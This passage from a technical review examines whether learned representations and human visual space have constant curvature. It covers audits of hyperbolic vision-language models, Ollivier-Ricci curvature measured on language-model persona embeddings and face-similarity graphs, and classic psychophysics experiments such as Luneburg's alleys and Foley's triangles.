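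The swap is good evidence that the models use this part of the hidden state to answer. It is weaker evidence for the cone shape, because the researchers trained the probe to find cones, and swapping family information could change the answers however that information is arranged. Baek and colleagues write that their results "might support" a universal geometry. They add that nobody knows how a language model represents a graph, which makes any proposed shape hard to check.

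Researchers can also recover hierarchies without assuming a cone. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear map for each level of a hierarchy, for example from countries to regions. Their five domains were places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted the place maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

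In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the correct parent in 52 per cent of cases for research topics and 93 per cent for organisations. The researchers also edited hidden states, for example by subtracting the direction for "part of France" from "Paris" and adding the one for "part of Germany". These edits made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the domain. The relevant information occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. All of these calculations use ordinary flat vectors, so the hierarchy is available to the model whether or not any distances in it are hyperbolic.

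### Models built in hyperbolic space

Some vision–language models are built to use hyperbolic space. A vision–language model turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where an image should lie close to its caption. CLIP, the best-known early example, compares the directions of these vectors. MERU (2023) placed them in hyperbolic space instead, and HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT build on its design.

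General concepts are meant to lie near the centre and specific ones farther out, like the root and tips of a tree. Each vector has an "entailment cone", a region that opens away from the centre. A caption such as "a dog" can describe many photographs, so training penalises the model when a photograph falls outside its caption's cone. HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT also learn from parts of images and the phrases that describe them.

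The designers chose a distance formula with constant curvature K = −c, so the curvature of the space is not in doubt here. Training adjusts the number c, usually within limits. PHyCLIP uses 64 small hyperbolic spaces, each with its own c. Researchers do need to test whether the vectors spread out far enough for the curvature to affect them.

Two points at the same distance from the centre, in directions 60 degrees apart, illustrate the problem. With K = −1, their separation is:

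| Distance from centre | Flat | Hyperbolic | Tree, through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.61 | 10 |

Close to the centre, the hyperbolic distance is within half a per cent of the flat one, but at 5 from the centre it is 72 per cent longer and approaches the tree distance. If the curvature weakens to K = −0.1, every length in a hyperbolic figure grows by a factor of √10, or 3.16, so the points have to be 15.8 from the centre to show the same 72 per cent difference. The curvature and the spread are therefore informative only together, and the useful quantity is u = √c × ρ, where ρ is the length of the vector in the model's hyperbolic coordinates. When u is small, it is almost equal to √c times the distance from the centre.

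### Two audits

In 2026, two groups independently checked whether these models use their curvature. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven released models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*. The highest u for any image was 0.37. The distortion they measured is about 2 per cent at that value and would reach 10 per cent at a u of 0.84. In the mid-sized MERU and HyCoCLIP models, the typical hyperbolic distance was 0.998 to 0.999 times the straight-line distance.

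The released models had a c of 0.1, the lowest value their settings allowed. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained all three designs on 13.1 million image–caption pairs, with the minimum c set to 0.1 in some runs and 0.001 in others. In the smaller HyCoCLIP model, lowering the minimum let c fall from 0.1 to 0.011, but the average length of the image vectors grew from 0.64 to 1.84. So u hardly changed, from 0.201 to 0.194, although c alone would suggest that the representation had become nine times less curved.

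Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, trained MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and their own implementation of ARGENT on about 3 million images. They show training curves for the smaller versions, in which the curvature parameter c started at 1 and fell to its lower limit of 0.1 within the first tenth of training. They also found that the exponential map, which carries each vector from the network's flat space into hyperbolic space, barely changed distances and angles.

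To test whether the models need this step, the researchers removed it from the trained models and used straight-line distances instead. Average classification scores changed by at most 0.09 percentage points and average retrieval scores by at most 0.23. Scores for the released versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP, which their developers trained on much more data, changed just as little.

To test whether curvature helps early in training, Byrman and colleagues also trained flat versions from scratch with the same objectives. The flat versions had the better average classification score in six of eight comparisons and the better retrieval score in seven. They also did better on 30 of 40 scores that account for the distance between concepts in a hierarchy. Byrman and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they conclude that the two kinds of model perform about equally, not that the flat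 ones are better.

In the flat models, vectors lay at nearly the same distances from the centre as in the hyperbolic ones. So even if phrases for parts of an image lie nearer the centre than full captions do, that alone is not evidence of hyperbolic geometry.

### Cones that exclude almost nothing

The entailment cones depend on the same quantity u. In the three designs that Kim and colleagues audited, the angle between a cone's axis and its edge is

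angle = arcsin(min(1, 0.2/u)).

The angle is 11.5 degrees at u = 1 and 30 degrees at u = 0.4. When u is 0.2 or less, the angle is 90 degrees and the cone covers half of the space. The caption vectors in the audited models had cones this wide. In the retrained HyCoCLIP models with the usual floor, at most 0.4 per cent of images fell outside their caption's cone, but a cone this wide would contain most images even if the model had not learned a hierarchy.

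Wide cones still exclude some pairs. In most of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, correct image-caption pairs met the cone condition 24 to 97 percentage points more often than shuffled pairs. This could simply be because matching images and captions point in similar directions, as they also do in CLIP's flat space.

The formula also explains why training drives c down. Lowering c reduces u, which widens the cones and brings more items inside them, so the penalty falls even if the model has learned nothing about which concepts are more general. In six training runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP, c fell from 1 to the floor, and the cone penalty pushed it down at every measured step of that fall. Removing the penalty delayed the fall by about 2,600 to 2,800 steps but did not prevent it, so the penalty speeds up the loss of curvature but is not its only cause.

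### Looking for order along the radius

Nearly flat models could still put general concepts closer to the centre. Kim and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs from a standard image dataset, each consisting of a specific class and the broader class it belongs to. They counted how often the specific class had the longer vector and compared this with the count for randomly re-paired classes. None of the released hyperbolic models gave the specific class the longer vector detectably more often than in the random pairs. The largest difference was about 5 percentage points, and in that case the specific class had the longer vector less often than in the random pairs.

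That test can miss small effects. When the researchers planted artificial hierarchies in the data, the test needed an excess of about 13.5 percentage points to detect them 80 per cent of the time. Shuffling the pairs also preserves any overall tendency for more specific classes to have longer vectors, so the test can't detect a hierarchy that the model encodes only by level. A separate test that compared classes within the same branch found a small difference in vector length in the mid-sized MERU model, but not in the corresponding HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP models.

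The researchers also moved step by step along paths through the hierarchy and recorded the nearest concept at each point. When they considered only concepts on the correct branch, all four models in the main test showed some ordering. When they considered the whole hierarchy, only one model did, and none reached the threshold they had set in advance for a usable hierarchy.

Kim and colleagues found that hyperbolic models group related concepts mostly through the directions of their vectors. Earlier work had reported that distances in these models match a dictionary-based tree of concepts better than distances in CLIP do. They reproduced this result, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.49 for released hyperbolic models and 0.37 for CLIP at the same size. But adding differences in vector length, or radius, to differences in direction explained at most 0.3 per cent more of the variation in tree distance.

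Kim and colleagues caution that these failures do not show that hyperbolic geometry is unsuitable for vision–language learning. They tested particular designs and training methods, and a model that kept u large and its cones narrow might behave differently. Byrman and colleagues also believe that better optimisation could make hyperbolic models perform much better. In the runs without the cone penalty, u rose to about 1.6 or 1.7 within the first 2,000 steps, which hints that training can at least reach the curved region. But u then shrank again, to about 0.1 in the two runs that Kim and colleagues continued for 40,000 steps.

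## Is the curvature the same everywhere inside a model?

The map of the night sky is the best candidate for constant curvature, because the sky has the same geometry in every direction. Few concepts are that symmetrical. The personalities a chatbot can adopt, or the faces a vision network can tell apart, may be crowded together in some regions and spread out in others, and the curvature may differ between those regions too. Checking this requires estimating the curvature separately in each region. The midpoint estimator can do that only where good midpoints exist, and they are rare in more than a few dimensions.

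Two recent studies used Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which gives a value to every link in a network of neighbouring points. Both found positive values in some places and negative values in others. It is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the model and how much from the network of points the researchers built.

### Moving mass between neighbourhoods

The measure relies on a property of smooth spaces. Take two small balls of the same size around nearby points x and y, and match up their points. In flat space, matching points are as far apart as x and y. Where the curvature is positive they are closer together on average, and where it is negative they are farther apart. The mathematician Yann Ollivier turned this into a calculation that also works on networks. Hickok and Blumberg (2025), in *Discrete scalar curvature as a weighted sum of Ollivier-Ricci curvatures*, use this version:

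1. Link each point to its near neighbours and give every link a length.
2. For a link from x to y, spread one unit of mass evenly over the neighbours of x and another over the neighbours of y.
3. Find the cheapest way to move the first unit of mass so that it matches the second. The cost of each move is the amount of mass times the distance it travels through the network, and the lowest total cost is W.
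4. Calculate the curvature of the link, κ = 1 − W/d, where d is the link's length.

For example, suppose a link from c to d joins two triangles, abc and def, and every link is 1 long. The neighbours of a are b and c, and the neighbours of b are a and c. The half unit of mass at c can stay there, and the half at b moves one step to a. So W is 0.5, and the link a–b has a curvature of +0.5.

For the link c–d, a third of a unit starts on each of a, b and d and must end up on c, e and f. The plan with the least total movement sends a third from a to c and a third from d to f, one step each, and a third from b to e, three steps. So W is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. Curvature tends to be positive on links inside a tight cluster and negative on links that bridge two clusters.

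Adding a link from b to e lets each third of the mass reach its destination in one step. W falls to 1, and the curvature of c–d rises from −2/3 to 0, although the points have not moved.

Ricci flow uses these values to change the lengths of the links. At each step, a link's new length is (1 − κ) times the current distance between its ends. In the original example, a–b shrinks to 0.5 and c–d stretches to 1.67. Repeating the step pulls the points within each cluster together and pushes the clusters apart, so researchers use the flow to find communities in networks. Richard Hamilton introduced the original Ricci flow in 1982 for smooth spaces, where it evens out the curvature. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) reports that the geometry of features in well-trained neural networks evolves in a similar way.

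Some claims of varying curvature are about how sharply a path turns, which is not a property of the space around it. In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) followed each word of a paragraph through the layers of the language model BERT and found that the paths turned by different amounts, with the path for "to" turning most sharply.

### Two thousand personas

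In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) measured Ollivier–Ricci curvature in three open-weight language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). They instructed each model to play about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician. About 1,500 came from a collection of synthetic personas covering professions, demographic groups and values, and 500 were literary characters from another dataset. Each persona answered 40 questions about everyday situations. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of each answer and subtracted the hidden state for the same question without a persona. They then averaged the differences for each persona to get a single point.

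Two standard estimates put the dimension of this cloud of points between 15 and 23, depending on the model and layer. The researchers linked each point to its 75 to 115 nearest neighbours, five times the estimated dimension, and then averaged the curvature over each persona's links. In all three models, professional personas, such as teachers and engineers, tended to have positive curvature, while fictional characters and personas with rare combinations of traits had negative curvature.

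Uneven sampling could produce the same result, since the professional personas formed dense clusters and the fictional characters were scattered. To check, Xu and colleagues divided the points into five bands by local density. Curvature still differed between types of persona within every band (p < 0.001). Across all the personas, the rank correlation between density and curvature was only 0.08 in the first model they report and 0.11 and 0.06 in the other two.

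They describe these correlations as not significant, but with about 2,000 points, a correlation of 0.08 is 3.6 standard errors from zero. Its small size matters more than its significance, and favours their conclusion. But such a small correlation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because if dense groups have positive curvature and sparse groups have negative curvature, density and curvature should be clearly correlated.

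The fictional characters came from a different dataset, so their descriptions may differ in style and detail as well as in personality. No density check can remove this confound from the comparison. The researchers also favoured characters with rare combinations of traits, partly to cover sparse regions where they expected high curvature.

### Do longer paths mean curvature?

Xu and colleagues also tested which kind of distance best predicts how similarly two personas behave. They compared the personas' answers to 150 further questions and built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves very differently. A distance passes a triplet if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance.

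| Distance between hidden states | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis (flat, with rescaled directions) | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap (paths through the network, ordinary lengths) | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Paths through the network, locally rescaled lengths | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Mahalanobis distance is the most useful flat baseline. It counts a step as longer if it goes in a direction along which personas vary little. The researchers' own distance also does this, but it uses a separate scale around each persona and adds up the steps along the shortest path through the network. It beat Mahalanobis distance by 2.9 to 3.9 percentage points. On Llama, its advantage over straight-line distance was 11.7 points for the pairs with the highest ratio of path length to straight-line length, and 1.4 points for the pairs with the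 lowest.

Xu and colleagues credit part of this gain to curvature. Their scores show that measuring distance along the data helps predict behaviour, even when they counted only multiple-choice answers. But a path through the network can be longer than a straight line for reasons unrelated to intrinsic curvature. Paths along a Swiss roll, for example, are much longer than the straight lines between their endpoints, although the sheet is intrinsically flat. Paths also have to go around any hole in a flat cloud of points. The local scales are another difference from the baseline, so comparing the two distances doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

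### Faces on a screen and in depth

The other study compares a network's local curvature with that of human judgements. Its first version, *Exploring Geometric Representational Alignment through Ollivier-Ricci Curvature and Ricci Flow* (Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues, 2025), used choices that 1,397 people made in an online experiment. Each trial showed three computer-generated faces, and the participant picked the one least like the other two. The experiment covered all 161,700 possible triplets of 100 faces.

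The researchers compared these judgements with VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise faces, and with an adapted version. They made the adapted version by keeping most of VGG-Face fixed and training new layers to predict which face people would pick. They then built one graph from the human judgements and one from each network's internal vectors.

The revised study, published as *Geometry matters* (2026), adds a comparison between static 2D faces and moving 3D ones. Each face had 5 to 10 neighbours, depending on how dense its surroundings were, and all links started with a length of 1. The researchers described the link curvatures in each graph as one or two bell-shaped groups.

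| Source of the graph | Centre of each group of link curvatures | Communities after Ricci flow |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2D | 0.18 and −0.08 | 7 |
| Network trained on 2D choices | 0.21 and −0.08 | 6 |
| People, 3D | 0.19 and −0.10 | 8 |
| Network trained on 3D choices | 0.07 | 6 |
| Original VGG-Face | 0.01 | 3 |

For 2D faces, the adapted network closely matched the human pattern of tight clusters joined by negatively curved bridges. For 3D faces, its link curvatures formed a single group, and the female faces did not form the coherent clusters found in people's judgements. People's judgements hardly differed between 2D and 3D faces. *Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments*, which describes the full experiment with 2,605 participants, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two. The network also predicted choices about as accurately for 3D faces as for 2D faces,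 so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in its curvature and clusters.

Standard representational similarity analysis (RSA) only partly detected the mismatch between people and the network on 3D faces. Their correlation for these faces was 0.54 with straight-line distances and 0.43 with cosine distances. With distances measured through the graph after Ricci flow, it was 0.33, compared with 0.63 for 2D faces. Torbati and colleagues conclude that this geometric measure is more sensitive to such mismatches.

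That is plausible, but Ricci flow exaggerates clusters by design, so it would also magnify small differences due to noise. The problem could also be found without curvature. When the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each face, ordinary straight-line distances also showed that the network matched people less well on female faces than on male ones. A single correlation for the whole table had averaged out this difference.

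The study compares patterns of clustering, and that comparison depends little on whether link curvature equals the curvature of a smooth surface. The question becomes very important if someone uses the two groups of links to argue that the space of faces lacks constant curvature.

### What the values depend on

The two triangles in the worked example fit in a flat plane, with every link 1 long and all unlinked points farther apart. They also fit on a large sphere and in the hyperbolic plane. The links have the same curvatures in all three cases because the calculation uses only the network. One link can therefore have a curvature of +0.5 and another −2/3 even when the space itself has constant curvature. The variation comes from the gap between the clusters. *Text Has Curvature* (2026) notes more generally that such measures describe a graph "chosen by the practitioner".

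The number of neighbours is one of those choices. Torbati and colleagues found four communities in the VGG-Face network when they linked every face to its ten nearest neighbours, and three when they let the number vary with density. Xu and colleagues found that their triplet scores changed by at most 1.3 percentage points when they used fewer or more neighbours. This suggests that the distances are stable, but it doesn't show that the curvature of each persona is equally stable.

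Short links introduce another bias, because they are likely to have positive curvature whatever the true curvature. Hickok and Blumberg explain that two very close points share most of their neighbours, so little mass has to move between them. They also note that nobody has shown that a plain average over a point's links, which Xu and colleagues used, approaches the curvature of the underlying surface. Their own average gives longer links more weight, and they prove that it approaches the surface's curvature for evenly sampled points.

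The persona study's metric lets density in by another route, because it measures lengths relative to the local spread of the data. Suppose that the points lie on a flat plane and thin out from the centre in a round bell curve with density ρ. With a fixed number of neighbours, the squared spread around a point is proportional to 1/ρ, so the metric multiplies squared lengths by cρ, where c is a constant. A plane stretched in this way has the curvature

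K = −Δ(log ρ) / (2cρ),

where Δ adds up the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions. For a bell curve of width σ, Δ(log ρ) is −2/σ² everywhere, so K = 1/(cρσ²). This is positive, and 7.4 times as large at two standard deviations from the centre as at the centre itself. The sampling alone has given a flat plane an uneven curvature. Matching points by density doesn't remove the effect either, because if two groups have different widths, the narrower one has the higher curvature at the same density.

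### From a graph to a smooth surface

Under the right conditions, link curvature approaches the curvature of a surface. For small neighbourhoods of radius ε on a surface of curvature K, it should be about ε²K/8. On a sphere of radius 1 with ε = 0.2, that is 0.005, a hundred times smaller than the +0.5 in the triangle example. Chance variation in which points are neighbours can easily hide a signal this small.

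Van der Hoorn, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Ollivier-Ricci curvature convergence in random geometric graphs*, were the first to prove that the two measures converge. They also explain why the usual calculation on a network with equal link lengths can't converge. Its values always lie between −2 and 1, whereas a smooth surface can have any curvature. A neighbourhood one link wide may also be too small for curvature to show. Their proof needs neighbourhoods that contain more and more points while shrinking in size. The face graphs, with 100 faces and links of length 1, are far from meeting these conditions. Van der Hoorn and colleagues add that different definitions of graph curvature can even give results with different signs.

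García Trillos and Weber (2023), in *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds*, also show that straight-line distances between neighbours are not accurate enough. For a link of length ε on a unit sphere, curvature changes the transport distance by about ε³/8, while the straight line is shorter than the arc by about ε³/24. Both shrink at the same rate, so the error stays about a third as large as the effect of curvature, however small the neighbourhoods are.

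Their guarantee also requires a very large sample in high dimensions. For n points in m dimensions, with m at least 3, the error includes a term proportional to

(log n / n)^(1/m) / ε³.

With 2,000 points in 20 dimensions, the part before the division is 0.76, and dividing by ε³ makes it larger for any radius below 1. Reducing the part before the division to 0.1 would take about 5 × 10²¹ points. This is a worst-case bound, and simulations by van der Hoorn and colleagues converged well outside the range their proof covers. But those simulations used two-dimensional surfaces and up to 131,072 points, so they are weak evidence that 2,000 personas in 20 dimensions would be enough.

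### The same steps on a known sphere

Varying link values would count against constant curvature if they varied more than the same procedure produces on a space whose curvature is known to be constant. For the persona study, such a control could work as follows:

1. Scatter 2,000 points over a sphere with about 20 dimensions, with clusters and gaps like those among the personas, and label the points in dense and sparse regions as two groups.
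2. Add noise similar to that in the hidden states.
3. Apply every step of the original analysis with the same settings, including the local scales, the choice of neighbours and the averaging over links.
4. Repeat this many times and record the difference in average curvature between the two groups.

If the real difference between professional and fictional personas were larger than nearly all the simulated ones, that would be evidence against a sphere. The control would have to include spheres of several sizes, as well as flat and hyperbolic spaces, because the claim being tested is that some constant curvature fits. Also running the method on an ellipsoid, whose curvature varies, would show whether it can detect real variation with so few points.

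Xu and colleagues tested their path lengths on artificial surfaces where the correct answer was known, and the curvature values need a similar test. That test must use unevenly spread points, because personas and faces are not spread evenly. García Trillos and Weber found nearly equal curvature values on almost all links when they spread 500 to 1,500 points evenly over an ordinary sphere, and the simulations by van der Hoorn and colleagues and by Hickok and Blumberg also used even sampling.

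Changing the size of the neighbourhoods would provide another check. If the values reflect a smooth surface and the neighbourhoods are small enough, halving the radius should divide the values by about four. Values that depend only on how much two neighbourhoods overlap need not follow this rule.

Even equal values for every link would not establish constant curvature. In the smooth limit, a link's value reflects Ricci curvature, which combines the curvatures of all the planes containing the link's direction, so differences between planes can cancel out. For example, pairs of positions, one on each of two unit spheres, form a four-dimensional space. Its Ricci curvature is the same at every point and in every direction, but a plane within one sphere has K = 1, while a plane that takes one direction from each sphere has K = 0. The persona space has 15 to 23 dimensions, more than enough for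 such differences to occur.

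## How has constant curvature been tested in human perception?

Psychologists were testing the curvature of human visual space decades before anyone could record a neural network's hidden states. Visual space is the arrangement of things as they look to a person, which can differ from their physical arrangement. It can't be measured directly, so the tests rely on people's judgements, such as whether two rows of lights look parallel. The most influential theory held that visual space is hyperbolic, with the same curvature everywhere. Later experiments mostly contradicted it, though some of their results have explanations other than varying curvature.

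### Two rows of lights

The theory grew out of an experiment that the psychologist Walter Blumenfeld published in 1913. Suppes (1977), in *Is Visual Space Euclidean?*, describes the set-up. A person sits in a dark room and faces two rows of small lights at eye level, one on each side, that run away into the distance. The two farthest lights stay in place, and the person moves the others to make two kinds of alley:

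- For a parallel alley, all the lights are on, and the person adjusts them until the rows look straight and parallel.
- For a distance alley, only the far pair and one nearer pair are on. The person adjusts the nearer pair until it looks as far apart as the far pair, then does the same for the next pair.

Blumenfeld's parallel and distance alleys differed, whereas in flat space they would coincide because parallel lines stay the same distance apart. Both alleys widened physically with distance, but the parallel alley widened more, so its nearer lights were closer together than those of the distance alley.

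In the 1940s the mathematician Rudolf Luneburg took this gap as evidence of negative curvature. He assumed that the walls of a parallel alley are shortest lines that start beside the observer, at right angles to a left-to-right line. If the far lights look 1 unit away and 0.4 apart, the walls in flat space also start 0.4 apart. In hyperbolic space with K = −1, the walls spread as they recede, so they must start 0.26 apart. On a sphere with K = 1, they converge, so they must start 0.70 apart. A distance alley is 0.4 wide throughout in all three spaces, so a parallel alley inside it indicates negative curvature.

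Eschenburg (1980), in *Is Binocular Visual Space Constantly Curved?*, calls the assumption about the walls crucial. Experimenters told observers that "parallel" meant neither converging nor diverging, but in hyperbolic space that description doesn't identify the lines Luneburg meant. If observers were thinking of other lines, the gap between the alleys doesn't measure curvature. Observers also see different numbers of lights in the two tasks, and extra lights can change how far apart two others look.

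### Constancy taken for granted

The alleys suggest the sign of the curvature, but Luneburg did not use them to test whether it is constant. He assumed that objects can move through visual space without changing shape, so he considered only spaces of constant curvature. Eschenburg found no convincing theoretical argument for this assumption and no systematic test of it, and described how the alleys could be used to test it.

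Let φ₀ be the angle between straight ahead and one of the far lights. For a nearer pair at a given distance, let φ_d be the corresponding angle in the distance alley and φ_p the angle in the parallel alley. If the curvature is constant,

(sin²φ_d − sin²φ₀) / (sin²φ_p − sin²φ₀) = cos²(√K · r₀),

where r₀ is how far away the far lights look. For negative K, the right-hand side becomes cosh²(√−K · r₀), which is 2.38 in the example above. The nearer pair's distance doesn't appear on the right, and neither does the width of the alley. The ratio should therefore be the same for every nearer pair and for alleys of every width, as long as the far lights look equally far away. Eschenburg also proves the converse, that if the ratio behaves this way, the curvature is constant.

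In another test, a matching task, two circles of lights surround the observer, and all the lights on each circle look equally far away. Two lights on the outer circle are an angle ψ₁ apart. The observer adjusts two lights on the inner circle until the gap between them looks the same size as the outer gap, leaving them an angle ψ₂ apart. If curvature is constant, the ratio (1 − cos ψ₁)/(1 − cos ψ₂) is the same whether the gap is wide or narrow.

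This test depends on using the right circles. Luneburg's theory predicts that lights look equally far away when they lie on a circle where the eyes turn inward by the same angle to look at each one. In 1966 the psychologist John Foley asked ten people to set lights at equal apparent distances, between 1.2 and 4.2 metres away. According to Suppes, none of them put the lights on the predicted circle.

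Estimates of K were also unstable. *Some Foundational Problems in the Theory of Visual Space* (Suppes, 1995) reports that they changed from day to day for the same person in the same experiment, and that a value from one task was a poor guide to the value from the next. In *Riemannian geometries of variable curvature in visual space* (Battro, 1976), 46 people used stakes to set out 406 alleys in open fields, 5 to 240 metres long. The calculated values of K varied even in sign, ranging from −1 to +1. Since these values depend on Luneburg's other assumptions, they are better evidence against his whole theory than against constant curvature alone.

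### Foley's two triangles

In 1972 Foley published a test that needs no formula for K. It asks whether a triangle keeps its shape when it moves, which is Helmholtz's free mobility. The observer sits at O, and a light A lies straight ahead. Suppes gives the steps:

1. Place a light B so that AB and OB look equal in length and perpendicular.
2. Place a light C so that OC looks equal in length to OB and perpendicular to it.
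3. Judge which looks longer, OA or BC.

The first step makes a triangle with a right angle at B, and the second makes one with a right angle at O. In both triangles, the sides that form the right angle have length OB. If figures can move without changing shape, the first triangle can slide and turn until its right angle and these two sides lie exactly on those of the second. The third sides then join the same two points, so OA and BC are equal.

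The argument works for every constant curvature. If the equal sides are 1 long, the third side is 1.27 on a sphere with K = 1, 1.41 in flat space and 1.51 in hyperbolic space with K = −1, but in each space it is the same for both triangles. Foley's 24 observers judged the third side of the copied triangle (BC) to be longer than that of the original (OA) in 40 of 48 trials. No single space of constant curvature therefore fits all of the judgements.

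One explanation is that the curvature varies from place to place. Another is that people do not judge lengths and angles in the same space. Suppose someone sees angles correctly but sees every length in depth as half its true size. If A is 2 metres ahead, this person puts B and C 1 metre ahead, with B 1 metre to the right and C 1 metre to the left. All the required matches then look correct. But BC looks 2 metres long because it runs from side to side, while OA looks 1 metre long because it runs in depth.

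Foley's other results support this second explanation. His observers judged visual angles nearly correctly but greatly overestimated widths relative to distances, and he suggested that partly independent processes produce the two kinds of judgement. The triangle results therefore rule out the single space of constant curvature that Luneburg's theory required for both, but lengths alone might still fit such a space.

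### Angles in an open field

Foley's test compares lengths, whereas Koenderink, van Doorn and Lappin (2000), in *Direct Measurement of the Curvature of Visual Space*, measured angles. They worked outdoors, with each observer standing at the centre of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2 to 20 metres. The observer turned a pointer at one corner until it seemed to aim straight at a target at another. Repeating this for the other corners gave two directions at each corner, and the angle between them was the triangle's perceived angle there.

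The angle sums differed from 180 degrees by as much as 30 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with a 30-degree surplus covers a twenty-fourth of the surface. Koenderink and colleagues concluded that the curvature is positive near the observer, negative farther away and close to zero at very large distances. If curvature were constant, the angle sums of all triangles would deviate from 180 degrees in the same direction, so a change of sign is evidence against constant curvature, whatever the unit of length.

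This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the alleys because it uses one kind of judgement throughout and doesn't assume a value for K. It does assume that pointing directions follow the shortest lines of a single space with definite distances. Cuijpers, Kappers and Koenderink (2000) note in *Investigation of visual space using an exocentric pointing task* that nobody had tested whether visual space has such distances.

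A later experiment tested only which points appear to lie on a straight line, without using distances or angles. In three dimensions, straight lines fit together into planes only if the curvature is constant. For example, lines from two corners of a triangle to the opposite sides should cross if the curvature is constant, but one can pass in front of the other if it varies.

Koenderink, Albertazzi and colleagues (2010), in *Does monocular visual space contain planes?*, tested 16 experienced vision researchers, who viewed three spheres on a large screen with one eye. Each observer changed the size of the middle sphere, which made it seem nearer or farther, until all three seemed to lie on a line. A series of these settings gave the apparent depth of the point where two lines crossed, measured along each line. The two depths differed significantly at the 5 per cent level for eight observers,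 when chance would produce about one such case. The ratio of the two depths was above 1 for four of these observers and below 1 for the other four.

An observer could also do this task without any impression of depth, by choosing a sphere of intermediate size. That strategy gives a ratio of about 1.12, and the researchers could not rule out that at least four observers had used it. The strategy doesn't explain the four ratios below 1. The other eight observers showed no clear violation, so people may differ in the geometry of their visual space, or at least in how they do the task.

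### A geometry for each set of conditions

In some conditions a flat space fits people's judgements well. *Differentiating between Affine and Perspective-Based Models for the Geometry of Visual Space* (Wagner, Hatfield and colleagues, 2018) reviews an earlier experiment in which people judged distances and angles among stakes in a grassy field. A flat plane with its depth shrunk to 0.45 of the true value fitted the distances, and a factor of 0.48 fitted the angles, so the two kinds of judgement roughly agreed, unlike in Foley's dark room. A uniformly shrunken plane is still flat, so it has constant curvature.

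But the shrinkage varies with distance. Depth looks stretched within about a metre of the observer and compressed beyond that, and the factor levels off at around 0.5 beyond 7 metres. The factor is also lower when there are fewer cues to depth. In their own experiments, Wagner and colleagues asked people to estimate the corner angles of squares on the ground at five distances. The four angles of a square add up to 360 degrees in flat space. The estimates added up to less than that for all but the nearest square, and the total fell with distance. This agrees with Koenderink's finding of negative curvature far from the observer, but people would also give these results if they underestimated angles when putting numbers on them.

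Results also depend on the instructions people are given. Railway tracks look as if they converge, yet people also see that they are parallel, so they can answer a question about the tracks' width in two ways. Wagner and colleagues conclude that any statement about the geometry of visual space applies to particular instructions and viewing conditions. *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception* likewise describes the geometry as depending on the experiment. Suppes goes further and gives up on a unified geometry, expecting a collection of fragments instead, perhaps a hyperbolic one for the alleys and something else for Foley's triangles.

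Luneburg's idea still has supporters. *Investigation of the neural origin of non-Euclidean visual space* (Mazumdar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) derives a hyperbolic visual space from how nerve cells respond to points of light. The researchers describe each response by a bell curve and use a standard measure of distance between bell curves. That measure has constant negative curvature for any set of bell curves, so they assume constant curvature rather than test it.

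### When similarity is not a distance

Psychologists also make maps of colours, animals or countries in which distance stands for dissimilarity, often by multidimensional scaling. Here it is less obvious that people's judgements of dissimilarity behave like distances. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that they often do not, for two main reasons.

Distance is the same in both directions, but similarity may not be. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. When 69 people had to choose between saying that North Korea is similar to China and saying that China is similar to North Korea, 66 preferred the first.

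Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist. But Jamaica and Russia seem to have almost nothing in common. Their dissimilarity appears larger than the Jamaica–Cuba and Cuba–Russia dissimilarities added together, which would violate the inequality.

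There are replies to both objections. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky pointed out in 1991 that many asymmetries come from the individual items and not from the relation between them. A well-known country may attract comparisons whichever country it is compared with. In models of this kind, the judged similarity of i to j is

F(s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)),

where s is the same in both directions, r and c are biases that belong to single items, and F is any increasing function. An experimenter can fit the biases and study the geometry of s.

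The example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia is harder to deal with. People seem to compare Jamaica with Cuba by geography and Cuba with Russia by politics, so asking about one respect at a time might remove the violation of the triangle inequality. One can also add a constant to all the ratings, because they have no natural zero. If the three dissimilarities are 1, 1 and 5, adding 3 makes them 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy the inequality.

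Repairing the distances by adding a constant makes curvature harder to measure. For example, if an item is halfway between two others, the three distances might be 1, 1 and 2. Adding 3 to each makes them 4, 4 and 5, so the item is no longer on the line between the others. Tests that use midpoints would then measure the effect of the added constant. The constant also makes all the distances proportionally more alike, which weakens the other tests.

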